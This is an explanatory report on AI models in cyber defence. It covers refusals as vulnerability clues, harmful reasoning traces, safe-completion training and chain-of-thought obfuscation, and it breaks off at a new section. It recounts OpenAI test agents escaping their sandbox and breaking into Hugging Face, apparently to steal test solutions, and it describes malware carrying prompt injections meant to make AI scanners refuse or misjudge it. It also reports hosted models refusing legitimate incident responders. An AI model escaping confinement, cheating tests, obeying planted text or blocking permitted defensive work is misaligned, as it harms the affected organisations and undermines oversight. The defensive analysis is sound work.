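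PentesterLab explains that defenders used to have some time after a patch became public, because an attacker had to notice which change mattered for security, understand why the programmers had made it, and reconstruct the original flaw before building an exploit. It argues that AI is quickly shortening the time between a fix and the reconstruction of the flaw. PentesterLab offers this as an opinion without measurements, but it is consistent with CVE-GENIE's costs. PentesterLab also thinks that defenders still have the advantage, since maintainers can use AI to write and deploy fixes faster, and an attacker has to find targets that have not updated.

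A simple model shows how these speeds interact. Suppose each computer has the same chance of being updated every day, and the average time to install a fix is τ (tau) days. An attacker takes *d* days to build an exploit after the fix appears. The share of computers still without the fix at that point is e^(−*d*/τ), where e is the base of natural logarithms, and each of these will wait another τ days on average. The average exposure per computer, counting those already safe as zero, is

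τe^(−*d*/τ).

With some invented numbers, this gives:

| Average days to install the fix | Days to build an exploit | Average days exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | 15.4 |
| 30 | 1 | 29.0 |
| 30 | 4 | 26.3 |
| 35 | 4 | 31.2 |
| 10 | 1 | 9.0 |

When attackers need one day instead of 20 to produce an exploit, exposure almost doubles. A software company might respond by leaving details out of its advisory. If this delays the exploit from the first day to the fourth, it reduces exposure by 2.7 days. But suppose hospitals also take the vaguer advisory less seriously, or need longer to work out whether it applies to them, and the average installation time rises from 30 days to 35. Exposure then becomes 31.2 days, which is worse than with the full advisory. Cutting the installation time to ten days reduces exposure far more than hiding the details does, even if the attacker has an exploit after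 one day.

Real installation times are less regular than this. Many computers update within hours and some wait for years, and attackers can aim at the slow ones. The model also treats every exposed day as equally dangerous, when a flaw may attract many attackers in its first week and few later. But it explains why leakage has a different price for different publishers. A company that can update its own servers before it says anything has no gap to worry about on those servers. A company whose software runs in thousands of hospitals has a long one and does not control when it ends. (Some vendors shorten the dangerous part by delaying publication of the details.)

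An AI model that writes an advisory or explains a patch also affects both numbers in the formula. It may help an attacker finish sooner, and it may help a technician see that she should install the fix today. All of these experiments counted successful attacks, and none measured whether repairs happened faster.

### A refusal as a clue

A model may also reveal information by declining to answer. In *When AI Guardrails Expose Vulnerabilities*, a post of 28 October 2026, CrowdStrike claims that the guardrails meant to keep models from helping attackers can also signal a problem, and that defenders can interpret and act on these signals. It calls this "Guardrail-Based Vulnerability Discovery". CrowdStrike sells security products, and no independent researchers appear to have tested the idea.

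A model's refusals could plausibly reveal which code is vulnerable if its safeguard reacts to flaws in the code. A defender could submit every file in a program with the same request and examine the files that the model refused to discuss. An attacker could do the same with any code they can obtain. How much either would learn depends on how often the model also refuses when the code is sound.

Suppose a program has 1,000 files, ten of which contain a serious flaw, and the safeguard blocks 42% of requests about flawed files. Anyone who picks a file at random has a 1% chance of picking a flawed one. The table shows how much more likely a file is to be flawed if the safeguard blocks a request about it.

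| Share of sound files blocked | Files blocked in total | Chance that a blocked file is flawed | Leakage (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 9 | 46% | 1.76 |
| 5% | 54 | 7.8% | 0.16 |
| 42% | 420 | 1% | 0 |

In the first row, refusals point fairly reliably to the program's weak points, although they miss more than half of them. In the last row, refusals give the user no information. Existing studies of refusal do not show which row is most realistic, because they mostly test models on code known to contain a flaw.

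In *MobileCybench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that look for vulnerabilities, the provider's safeguards blocked Claude Opus 4.8 in 24 of 96 runs and Claude Opus 5 in 42 of 99. There were no blocks in 276 runs with GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the open-weight GLM-5.2. If blocks depended mainly on the flaw, the models would probably agree more. The provider's policy clearly matters a great deal, although the Claude models also ran in a different agent program from the rest. Opus 5 met no block in 57 of its 99 runs, so a defender who took the absence of a block as a sign of sound code would often have been wrong.

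The timing of a block also affects what an attacker can learn from it. In the tests by Saebo and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra nearly always refused before it had worked on the code, so its refusals can reveal little about where a flaw is. Blocks on GPT-5.6 Terra came much later on average, when it might already have found something. In MobileCybench, the block was the last event in 31 of the 42 blocked Opus 5 runs, but the agent still triggered the flaw in seven of the 42. An attacker watching such an agent could reasonably look harder at whatever it was doing just before the block. No one seems to have tested whether that would help.

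An attacker learns nothing about a particular piece of code from a model that refuses every proof of concept, as the five strictest models did in those tests. A more discriminating safeguard would refuse fewer defenders, but each refusal would depend on a judgment about the code, so an attacker would learn more from it. If a blocked request is passed to an older model, as happened with Claude Opus 5.5, the user gets an answer, but she still gets the clue a refusal would have given her if she can see the switch.

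Some refusals have nothing to do with a flaw, so a refusal is a weaker clue that one exists. Campbell links refusals to attack vocabulary that includes ordinary programming words such as "bypass", so a harmless file might trigger a block because a programmer used that word in a comment. Refusals can also come from the model itself. Cloudflare's copy of Mythos Preview lacked the extra safeguards of Anthropic's public models but still resisted some legitimate security research.

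A fair test would use pairs of files that are identical except that one has a flaw and the other has it repaired. Researchers would send the model the same request about each file and compare how often it refused. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* used similar pairs of Python functions to train a simple classifier on the internal activity of open-weight models as they read the code. When tested on real flaws of types absent from its training data, the classifier picked up signs of insecure code that the models missed when asked directly.

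So a model's internal activity can carry information about a flaw that its answer leaves out. This gives some support to CrowdStrike's idea, because a refusal might depend on the same information. But the study did not examine refusals, and many blocks come from a separate safety classifier that may use only the text. The study also points to an easier method for anyone with an open-weight model, who can read its internal activity directly or ask it to look for flaws. If an attacker can download the code, he may learn little more from mapping another model's refusals.

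## Experiments: separating the reasoning trace from the final answer

A model may work through an attack in detail before it writes a careful answer. If users can read the reasoning trace, a careful answer does little to keep those details from them. A developer can hide the trace, train the model to write a safe answer whatever the trace contains, or try to train the answer without affecting the trace.

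### Harmful traces behind safe answers

*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that labels each request, trace and answer as safe or unsafe. The paper gives the example of a user who asks how to get a banned item past airport security. The model refuses in its final answer, but its trace describes ways to hide the item. Two other benchmarks label only traces. *Reasoning Shield* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) grades whole traces, and *HarmThoughts* (Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) labels them sentence by sentence.

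| | ReasoningShield | HarmThoughts | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Four open-weight, four commercial | Four open-weight | Two open-weight, each with and without its refusals |
| Material | 9,200 traces | 1,018 harmful traces (56,931 sentences) | 5,000 traces with their answers |
| Labels | Safe, potentially harmful, harmful | 16 types of sentence | Safe, unsafe |
| Who labelled it | Mostly AI models for 7,000 training traces, people for 2,200 test traces | An AI model, after people had labelled 691 sentences | Mostly three AI models, by majority vote |

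These benchmarks don't clearly show how often a harmful trace leads to a safe answer. Li and colleagues describe it as uncommon. An unsafe trace usually leads to an unsafe answer, but the model sometimes reconsiders. Wu and colleagues report that 46% of traces and 45% of answers were unsafe, but these totals are consistent with almost any rate of disagreement between trace and answer. If every unsafe answer followed an unsafe trace, only 1% of all cases would combine an unsafe trace with a safe answer. If none did, the figure would be 46%, and another 45% of cases would combine a safe trace with an unsafe answer. So if harmful traces often led to safe answers in this material, safe traces led to unsafe answers almost as often.

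The rate is probably different in ordinary use. Half of TRACE's models had been edited to suppress refusals, and a model that seldom refuses gives few safe answers that a harmful trace could precede. The researchers also discarded more than a third of the possible cases because the trace or the answer was missing.

Kakkar and colleagues compared two models on seven requests for which the models had received different safety scores. In two of the seven, the model with the safer score had a larger share of harmful sentences in its trace (62.5% against 41.7% in one case). The researchers conclude that safe outputs can mask unsafe reasoning. But the scores seem to come from ReasoningShield, which graded the traces and not the final answers, and the safer score still meant "potentially harmful". The comparison therefore shows that one grade for a whole trace can be misleading, but it doesn't show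 how often traces and answers disagree.

Most of these models are small, and the harmful requests are plainly harmful, although some are disguised as role-play or code. None of the three benchmarks was designed to test requests for help with defence. The hospital technician's question about malware that survives a restart is legitimate, but a useful trace might go through half a dozen places where such malware hides. ReasoningShield calls a trace safe only if nobody could misuse it, and harmful if it contains details that directly help someone do harm. It is unclear how its graders would label a trace that she needs but that could also help someone else do harm.

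### How well detectors read traces

A developer who wants to show traces to users could have a safety classifier check them first. Li and colleagues tested six existing classifiers on 800 answers and 800 traces from commercial models, about half of them unsafe. They scored each classifier by F1 (out of 100), which combines the share of flagged texts that are unsafe with the share of unsafe texts that the classifier flags.

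Every classifier did worse on traces than on final answers. The first version of Meta's Llama Guard dropped the most, from 42.1 on answers by xAI's Grok 3 to 6.9 on its traces. A trace is much longer than an answer, and a model may raise a dangerous idea halfway through and end with a harmless conclusion. But the classifiers were poor at judging answers too. On a set that is half unsafe, a classifier that flagged everything would score about 67. Only one of the 18 published scores for answers, and none of those for traces, is higher.

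Detectors did much better when given instructions on what to look for. Li and colleagues built their own three-billion-parameter detector and also tested general-purpose models with two prompts, the standard one for Llama Guard and one that told the model to examine a trace step by step.

| Detector | F1, open-weight models' traces | F1, commercial models' traces |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 56.2 | 33.7 |
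| GPT-4o, standard instructions | 76.0 | 65.6 |
| GPT-4o, instructions for traces | 87.8 | 80.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, instructions for traces | 89.0 | 82.5 |
| ReasoningShield-3B | 91.8 | 81.4 |

The new detector beat GPT-4o by 15.8 points on both kinds of trace when GPT-4o had the standard instructions. With the better instructions, GPT-4o made up most of the difference, but the same instructions made Google's Gemma 3 considerably worse. The new detector's main advantage is that it is small enough to run on every trace with little compute. It was trained only on traces from the four open-weight models, which may explain its lower score on traces from the commercial models.

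In TRACE, 18 detectors averaged 66.3 on traces and 70.5 on answers. The average detector did little better on traces than flagging everything, which would have scored about 63. The best one, YuFeng-XGuard-8B, scored 84.3. It missed 13.7% of the unsafe traces and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the safe ones.

If the detector had the same error rates in a service where only one trace in a thousand was unsafe, more than 99% of the traces it flagged would be safe. Everyday traces are probably easier to recognise as safe than the ones in TRACE, so the real figure may be lower. But the false alarms would mainly affect people like the technician, because the safe traces that most resemble dangerous ones are about defence.

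The developer might prefer to remove only the dangerous passages, which requires a detector that can find them. The best detector in TRACE scored only 14.9 out of 100 for traces, measured by how much its output overlapped with the passages the labellers had picked out. This test was rather harsh, because a detector lost points for explaining a danger in its own words. In a small check of 120 risky traces by Li and colleagues, human reviewers agreed that the team's detector had pointed to relevant evidence in 89.2% of them.

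Individual sentences are difficult to judge without the rest of the trace. Kakkar and colleagues point out that a model may write that something is illegal just before it refuses, or as a token warning before it gives instructions. Methods that scored between 0.70 and 0.85 (on a scale from 0 to 1) at separating harmful sentences from others scored only 0.25 to 0.50 at telling all 16 types apart. A small model trained on the benchmark reached 0.64, but most of the benchmark's labels came from Claude Sonnet 4.6, so that score partly measures how well the small model reproduces Claude's labels.

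A sentence such as "the attacker would look for the backups next" may appear word for word in both the technician's trace, where it is part of an adversary model, and an attacker's trace, where it is part of a plan.

### Thinking can make the answer worse

Hiding the trace is not enough, because reasoning can also make a model's final answer more harmful. In *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sent 2,000 harmful requests to three sizes of Qwen3, an open-weight model that lets users turn its thinking on or off. A safety classifier judged the answers.

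| Model | Harmful answers, thinking off | Harmful answers, thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 35.4% | 41.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 32.3% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 30.9% | 41.5% |

All three models gave more harmful answers with thinking on. With 2,000 requests, the increases in the smallest and largest models are unlikely to be due to chance, but the increase in the middle one is less certain. The result may also depend on the classifier, which could react to changes in the answers' style or length. Other model families might behave differently.

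Mao and colleagues then examined the traces behind unsafe answers. In nearly 80% of the cases they analysed, the model identified the request as harmful but then reasoned its way to answering, which they call "self-jailbreak". In more than half of these cases, the model concluded that adding a warning would be enough. In most of the others, it concluded that the user probably had a good reason for asking, such as being a student.

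HarmThoughts, by contrast, found that in about 70% of the traces that reached harmful content, the five sentences before that content contained neither a safety concern nor an excuse. The two findings may be compatible, since a model could recognise the danger at the start of a trace and never return to it. The studies also used different requests and mostly different models.

Assuming that a user has a good reason is a mistake when an attacker is asking but correct when the technician is, so training a model never to assume this will probably make it refuse more defenders. Mao and colleagues tested their training methods on harmful requests and on math, science and programming problems, but those tests would not show whether a model had started to refuse legitimate security requests.

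### Hiding, encrypting and summarising the trace

Li and colleagues write that almost all developers of reasoning models let users read the full trace. OpenAI was already an exception. When it released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it hid the raw trace from users and showed them a model-written summary instead. It cited user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the traces.

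Anthropic showed raw reasoning traces with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, but it encrypted passages that its safety systems flagged as potentially harmful. Users could not read these passages, but the model could still use them to write a harmless answer. Anthropic switched to summaries of the traces with Claude 4 in May 2025, and Google introduced them for its Gemini models at about the same time.

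Encryption also lets a model reuse its earlier reasoning without the user seeing it. A model halfway through a long job needs that reasoning when the user sends another message. The developer can give the user's software an encrypted copy of the trace, which the software returns with the next message. The model can then continue from where it stopped.

Hiding the trace may also make a model harder to jailbreak, because an attacker can learn from a visible trace how the model decides whether to refuse. But the protection is limited. Li and colleagues cite an attack that hijacked the reasoning steps of o1 and o3 and cut their refusal rate from 98% to 2%, even though OpenAI hid both models' raw traces from users.

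A summary is another output, so it can leak information that the answer leaves out. Suppose the security adviser recommends new locks for all eight doors. The burglar learns nothing from her letter about which door is weak. But if she encloses a summary of her work saying she spent most of her time on the north side, he can guess that the weak door is one of the four there. The probability he assigns to the weak door rises from *a* = 1/8 to *b* = 1/4, so by the leakage formula, *b* ln(*b*/*a*), the summary leaks 1/4 × ln 2, or about 0.17 nats.

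A summary of a model's trace could give the same kind of hint by mentioning which component the model examined longest or which approach it tried and abandoned. The delay before the answer could also be a hint if the model thinks longer about flawed code. A careful developer would therefore check what the summary and the answer reveal together.

Hiding the trace also has a drawback for the technician, who may want to know whether the model considered other explanations before it told her which entry to remove. A useful summary could include the evidence that this entry appears in her log but not on a clean computer, and that two other suspicious entries belong to the hospital's printer software. She could check this evidence, most of which is about her own computer and would not help someone attack another one. A summary that listed every place the model had considered would be closer to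 a general guide to hiding malware.

None of this helps the developer of an open-weight model, because anyone who runs the model can read the trace before any other program can summarise or encrypt it.

### Safe-completion

OpenAI's safe-completion training concentrates on the answer. The model first learns from examples of reasoning about a written safety policy. It then practises by reinforcement learning, in these steps:

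1. The model receives a request and writes a response.
2. A grader judges how far the response breaks the safety policy. A serious breach costs more than a minor one.
3. A grader judges how helpful the response is. It gives credit for doing what the user asked, and also for indirect help, such as explaining why the model can't go further and suggesting something safe.
4. The training makes responses with a high combined score more likely.

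Unlike refusal training, this doesn't require deciding whether a technician or an attacker is asking, because the model can choose an answer that would be acceptable to give to either.

The building with the weak door is a harmless example. Someone asks the adviser, "Why does my side door sometimes open without a key in winter?" The adviser knows that this make of latch shrinks in the cold and fails to catch, and that a person outside can then open the door with a simple trick. Suppose a grader scores each possible reply from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and for safety, then multiplies the two scores. The scores here are invented.

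| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains the fault, the repair and the trick for opening the door | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Explains the fault, how to test the latch from inside and how to repair it | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Declines to explain and recommends a locksmith | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.30 |
| Declines and says nothing else | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |

The best reply tells the owner why her latch is faulty, how to test it and how to repair it, but not how to break in. She loses almost nothing, since she doesn't need to know that. Multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores means the model can't make up for a dangerous answer by being very helpful, or for a useless one by being very safe. Under refusal training, the model would have had no reason to leave out the break-in method if the trainers had considered the question harmless. If they had considered it harmful, the owner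 would not have learned that her latch was faulty.

This works well because the repair and the trick are separate. The technician's case is harder, since she and the attacker want the same detail. A high-level answer could tell her that malware often adds itself to the list of programs that start with the computer, and that she should compare the list with one from a clean machine. It would omit the exact entry, so she would need more time. A sensible policy might allow the exact answer anyway, because many textbooks list the usual places. Under safe-completion, whoever writes the policy makes that decision.

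OpenAI tested safe-completion training in controlled experiments and by comparing GPT-5, which had this training, with o3, which had refusal training. It reports that on dual-use requests, the safe-completion models were safer and their remaining mistakes were less serious. They were also much more helpful, because they replaced many flat refusals with partial answers or safe alternatives. They were rated better in both human and automated evaluations.

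The controlled experiments are better evidence than the comparison between GPT-5 and o3. GPT-5 is newer, more capable and different in many other ways, so that comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from safe-completion. OpenAI also wrote the policy, trained the models and arranged the evaluations. An evaluator who prefers a partial answer to a refusal may be a poor judge of whether that answer would have been enough to clean an infected computer.

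Safe-completion can help a defender only if her request reaches the model. In the 2026 tests by Saebo and colleagues, separate safety controls caused nearly all the closed models' refusals, often before the model had done any work. Because the grader judges one answer at a time, an attacker can still combine several acceptable answers in a decomposition attack.

A model trained with safe-completion has good reason to think through the attack in full, because it has to recognise which details to leave out of its answer. Its reasoning trace may therefore contain exactly the information that the answer omits, so a developer who uses this training has to be more careful about who can read the trace.

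### Training the answer without training the trace

If the developer hides the trace, the simplest policy would be to reward good answers and never judge the reasoning. Li and colleagues describe most current training as close to this, with rewards for accurate and safe answers and little attention to whether the trace is safe.

But training the answer can also change the trace. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Jacob Drori and colleagues, November 2025) shows this and describes two ways it can happen ("chain of thought" is another name for a reasoning trace). First, the same model writes both texts, so if it learns to avoid a subject in its answers, it may start to avoid it in its traces too. Second, the model reads its own trace before writing its answer, so a trace that looks safe makes a safe answer more likely. Training that rewards the answer then also reinforces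 writing such traces.

A small calculation shows how the second effect works. Suppose a model writes a detailed trace about the attack half of the time and a vague one otherwise. Its answers include some of the dangerous detail 30% of the time after a detailed trace and 10% of the time after a vague one. If a safe answer gets a reward of 1 and an unsafe one gets 0, the average reward is 0.7 after detailed traces and 0.9 after vague ones. Suppose each round of training multiplies the frequency of each kind of trace by its average reward, then rescales the two to total 100%. After ten rounds, detailed traces fall from 50% to about 7.5%, even though no grader has read the traces.

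The outcome changes if the reward also depends on how helpful the answer is. Suppose a safe answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness after a detailed trace and 0.6 after a vague one, because the model understood the problem better. The average reward is then 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 for detailed traces and 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 for vague ones. After ten rounds, detailed traces make up about 82% of all traces.

| What the training rewards | Average reward, detailed trace | Average reward, vague trace | Detailed traces after ten rounds |
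|---|---|---|---|
| Safety only | 0.70 | 0.90 | 7.5% |
| Safety × helpfulness | 0.63 | 0.54 | 82% |

The numbers are invented, and real training is less regular, but the example gives a reason to include difficult defensive tasks in safety training. Reasoning about attacks never increases the model's reward when the training set contains only harmful requests, but it does when the set also includes requests from technicians who need to clean compromised computers and the graders can tell whether the advice would work.

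#### Using separate parts to reason and to write

Drori and colleagues tested two ways to protect the reasoning trace. In the first, training applies the penalty for a bad answer only to the words of the answer, not to the trace. In the second, one model reasons and another writes the answer, so the writing model can learn to withhold sensitive information without changing the reasoning model. In their experiments, both methods gave a better combination of readable traces and good performance than ordinary training did.

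Separating the reasoner from the writer would suit defensive work. In the building example, the adviser would write frank notes about every door, and an assistant would turn them into a letter for the owner. If a letter gave away too much, the company would retrain only the assistant, so the adviser would still think about burglars as thoroughly as before. But because the assistant has read the notes, a burglar may persuade her to repeat them, just as a user may jailbreak a model that writes answers from another model's trace. The developer can reduce this risk by having the reasoner pass on only what the writer needs, but the reasoner then has to be trained to choose what to pass on, which puts some training pressure back on its reasoning.

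Safety Backtrack, one of the methods that Mao and colleagues tested, also trains the model on only part of what it writes. They took traces in which a model had reasoned its way to a harmful answer, and added a passage in which the model checked its reasoning and corrected itself, followed by a safe answer. They then trained the model only on the added passage and the safe answer, keeping the original reasoning as context.

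Training Qwen3-8B on the whole text, including the original reasoning, left it much more vulnerable to attack than training it without the reasoning. On one set of disguised harmful requests, 22.4% of attacks succeeded, compared with 8.0% without the reasoning. On another set, which used an automated jailbreak, the figures were 59.8% and 26.8%. This is fairly good evidence that developers should be selective about which parts of a trace they train on. It is less relevant to grading traces, because the model was learning to copy examples and not to earn a reward.

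Safety Backtrack also tends to produce the problem from the start of the airport example. The model can still write harmful reasoning, as long as it then corrects itself and answers safely. That is a good result if only the developer sees the trace, but a bad one if everyone can read the harmful reasoning.

#### What happens when a developer judges the trace

A developer who wants to show traces to users could instead penalize the model whenever a trace contains harmful detail. The model might then drop that line of thought, which could make it worse at defense. Or it might keep the thought but write it more vaguely, or do more of the reasoning without writing it down, and the trace would look safe without showing what the model had considered. The same training could produce a mixture of these effects, and a developer would have trouble telling from the traces alone which had occurred.

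Some of Mao and colleagues' results suggest that safety training can damage reasoning. They compared several methods that train models on safe traces and answers. SafeKey, one of the strongest at preventing harmful answers, cut the average attack success rate on Qwen3-32B from 39.8% to 9.6%, but it also lowered the model's average score on mathematics, science and programming tests from 85.8 to 75.0. Their own method, Safety Recomposition, rewrites only the parts of a trace in which the model made excuses. It cut the attack success rate to 6.1% and lowered the average test score only to 84.9.

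So the damage is avoidable, at least for general reasoning. But defenders often have to think about how to break into something, which solving a mathematics problem doesn't require. A method could therefore leave mathematics scores unchanged and still remove much of what a model would need to predict an intruder's next move. HumanEval, the programming test in this comparison, consists of short, ordinary coding problems and would probably not reveal the loss.

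An answer may not depend much on the trace. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) finds that a model can learn to give rewarded answers that its written reasoning did not produce. Traces that did well on the paper's measures more often contained concrete intermediate steps and explicit calculations. If a trace about malware had little effect on the answer, the developer could shorten or remove it and the technician would lose nothing. But then a harmless-looking trace would also be poor evidence that the model had stopped reasoning about attacks.

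Developers have another reason to leave traces alone. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* lists trace monitoring as one of several layers of protection, and monitoring is less useful if the model has learned to make its traces look good.

A developer can also accidentally break a policy of not grading traces. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examines such a case at OpenAI in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* (CoT is chain of thought, and RL is reinforcement learning). During some of the training of recent OpenAI models, AI graders that helped set the reward could read the traces. OpenAI investigated whether this had made the traces less informative and argued that it had not, and Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed with the analysis. Outside review is a useful check, but this one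 had to rely largely on evidence that OpenAI chose to share.

For a model that runs on the developer's own servers, the most promising arrangement is to leave the reasoning trace ungraded and hidden, and to train and check everything the user sees, including the summary. The developer then has to accept that its records will contain a lot of frank reasoning about attacks, and guard them. The developer of an open-weight model can't hide the trace, so every user can read whatever frank reasoning it contains. Training the model to be more discreet in its traces may make it less useful for defense, for example to a hospital that runs it on its own computers.

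## Reports from the field: blocked defenders and attackers who pose as defenders

The students in the cyber defence competition ran into refusals while protecting practice networks, and Hugging Face ran into them in July 2026 while investigating a real break-in.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The intruders were AI agents that OpenAI was testing. OpenAI says an unreleased research model was responsible for much of the activity and that GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The test was based on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which an agent must turn a known flaw in real software into a working exploit. Willison (2026) explains in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that OpenAI had turned off the unreleased model's guardrails for the test.

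The agents were supposed to stay cut off from the open internet, but they got out through a previously unknown flaw in a program that supplied them with software packages. They took over a server that a customer of another company had left unsecured, and used it to break into the system that processes datasets at Hugging Face. Hugging Face believes they were trying to cheat on the test by stealing its solutions. The only customer content they opened was five datasets that seemed connected to the test.

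Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, according to the summary quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The agents took these actions between early on 9 July and the afternoon of 13 July, at an average of nearly three a minute. At half a minute per action, one person would need about 18 working days to read them all. Most of the actions failed, so an investigator also had to pick out the few that mattered.

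Hugging Face therefore used AI for much of the work. A language model that sorts its security alerts had already helped reveal the intrusion. AI agents then went through the log to reconstruct the order of events, list the passwords and keys the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company says this took hours instead of the usual days.

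### Hosted models block the investigation

The investigators began with commercial models that run on their developers' servers. They had to submit large amounts of material the intruder had left behind, including real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face complained that the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

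Hugging Face first named the models on 27 July, in a longer technical account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that they were Anthropic's Opus and Fable models and had "refused a large part of that work". This wording suggests that the hosted models did some of the work, although the first disclosure had given the impression that they were no use at all.

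Log analysis is unusually easy to block. Suppose an investigator sends the log in batches of 100 actions, and each action independently has a 1 in 200 chance of triggering a safety classifier. The classifier will block 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39%, of the batches. At 1 in 50, it will block about 87%. Smaller batches would get more of the log through, but the classifier would still be most likely to block the actions that look most like an attack, which the investigator most needs to understand.

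Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai had released about a month earlier. Fortune (2026) cites a report that GLM-5.2 was on a par with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The investigators ran it on their own servers, where it helped them decipher most of the commands that the agents had split up and encrypted. Running it there also meant that Hugging Face did not have to send the working credentials in the log to another company.

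Hugging Face has not said how much time it lost to the refusals. It detected the intrusion in the week of Monday 13 July and published its disclosure that Thursday, so the failed attempts can't have taken more than a few days and may have taken only an hour or two.

Hugging Face said the experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models, and that it was passing feedback to the providers. It advised other defenders to choose a capable model they can run themselves and test it before they need it. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* gives incident responders similar advice. SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic already had programmes that gave approved users access to their most capable models for security work. Hugging Face did not say in its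 disclosure whether it belonged to either. Its business is hosting open-weight models, so it also had a commercial interest in its advice to defenders.

### The safety penalty

The title of *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026) refers to what defenders lose when safeguards designed for the general public block legitimate security work. Bianco writes for Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the network equipment company Cisco. When a model won't explain a piece of malware, an analyst has to analyze it by hand and may not have time during a live attack.

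Bianco accepts that the penalty used to be worth accepting, because the best hosted models were far better than the alternatives at reasoning and coding. He thinks this has changed within a few months. Hosted models such as Fable have become better at security work, but their safeguards have become stricter, and open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning. He recommends that security teams record how often their models refuse and keep a fallback model that won't refuse.

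He doubts that most organisations could have switched models as quickly as Hugging Face did. The hospital technician, for example, probably has neither the servers nor the experience. One commenter on Hugging Face's disclosure asked whether a smaller model would be enough for organisations without expensive hardware. Another replied that four desktop AI computers could run GLM-5.2 well enough for this kind of work. If that is right, a hospital could afford a fallback model, although someone would still have to set it up and test it before an attack.

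Bianco also claims that safety restrictions don't hinder attackers, because attackers can choose a model that doesn't refuse them or strip the safety training out of one that does. The Hugging Face incident is weak evidence for this. OpenAI had removed the agents' guardrails for a test, which it would not do for a criminal.

The claim is more convincing for an attacker who runs an open-weight model. In the tests by Saebo and colleagues, such models refused almost nothing and wrote working exploits for most of the tasks. But an attacker limited to these models gives up whatever advantage the best hosted models still have. On ExploitGym in May 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 120 and GPT-5.4 solved 54, while every other combination of model and agent program solved fewer than 15. GLM-5.2 came out a month later, and if it really is as good as GPT-5.5 at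 this kind of task, an attacker limited to open-weight models now gives up much less.

Bianco's own account suggests that bans put attackers at some disadvantage. He says that after providers banned state-sponsored groups, the groups moved to models they host themselves. If the move had no drawbacks, they would have had little reason to wait for a ban.

Refusals also affect attackers and defenders at different times. An attacker can spend a month finding a model that suits him and then choose when to strike, but a defender who discovers during an attack that her model refuses to help has to solve the problem that night. She can avoid most of this disadvantage by preparing a fallback, so the advice from Hugging Face and Bianco is sensible even if refusals also hinder attackers somewhat.

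### Malware written to be refused

Some attackers have tried to make a defender's model refuse. ESET, a security company, found an example in a script that a Russia-aligned group called UAC-0099 used against a target in Ukraine. The script, written to install other malicious software, included a request for help with a prohibited weapon. The request was in a comment, which is text that the computer ignores when it runs a program. ESET believes the group wanted an AI scanner to read the comment and refuse to continue before reaching the malicious code.

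ESET calls the trick GuardBreaker and classes it as a simple form of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides text for a model in material that someone else asks the model to process. It can work because language models cannot reliably distinguish their user's instructions from the text they are examining. In this case, the defender asked only whether a file was safe, but the model received the attacker's forbidden request as part of hers.

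The comment is good evidence of what the group intended, since it has no effect on how the script runs. ESET does not report whether any scanner refused to read the file.

In a similar case reported in June 2026, attackers put malicious code into several Python packages, including legitimate tools for biologists. Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) quotes an analysis that SC Media attributes to the security company Socket. The attackers had placed false instructions and forbidden content ahead of the malicious code. Socket's researchers thought this could make a model refuse to analyze the file, or confuse it, if a scanner gave the model the start of the file without marking the text as untrusted. They added that conventional methods, such as searching for known patterns or watching how a program behaves, still worked.

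Other attackers have tried to get a wrong answer from the model instead of a refusal. Check Point Research's *AI Evasion* describes what it calls the first documented case of malware containing text meant to make an AI tool classify it as harmless. The attempt failed. ESET mentions another file that repeated one phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently to fill the model's working memory before the model reached the malicious part.

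If a scanner treats a file without a verdict as clean, an attacker who provokes a refusal gets through. ESET recommends that a missing verdict trigger further checks, and that no single language model decide whether code is safe. With those rules, the trick may even help the defender, because ordinary software seldom contains requests for weapons.

That benefit disappears if the model also refuses a lot of harmless code. Suppose a scanner reads 10,000 files a day, five of which contain such a comment, and the model refuses all five. (These numbers are invented.)

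| Harmless files refused | Refused files to check each day | Share of them that are malicious |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 15 | 33% |
| 1% | 105 | 4.8% |
| 10% | About 1,000 | 0.5% |

An analyst can carefully check 15 refused files, but if there are 1,000, she will probably start letting them through, which is what the attacker wanted. An attacker could create such a backlog by putting forbidden text in many harmless files.

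### Attackers who claim to be testers

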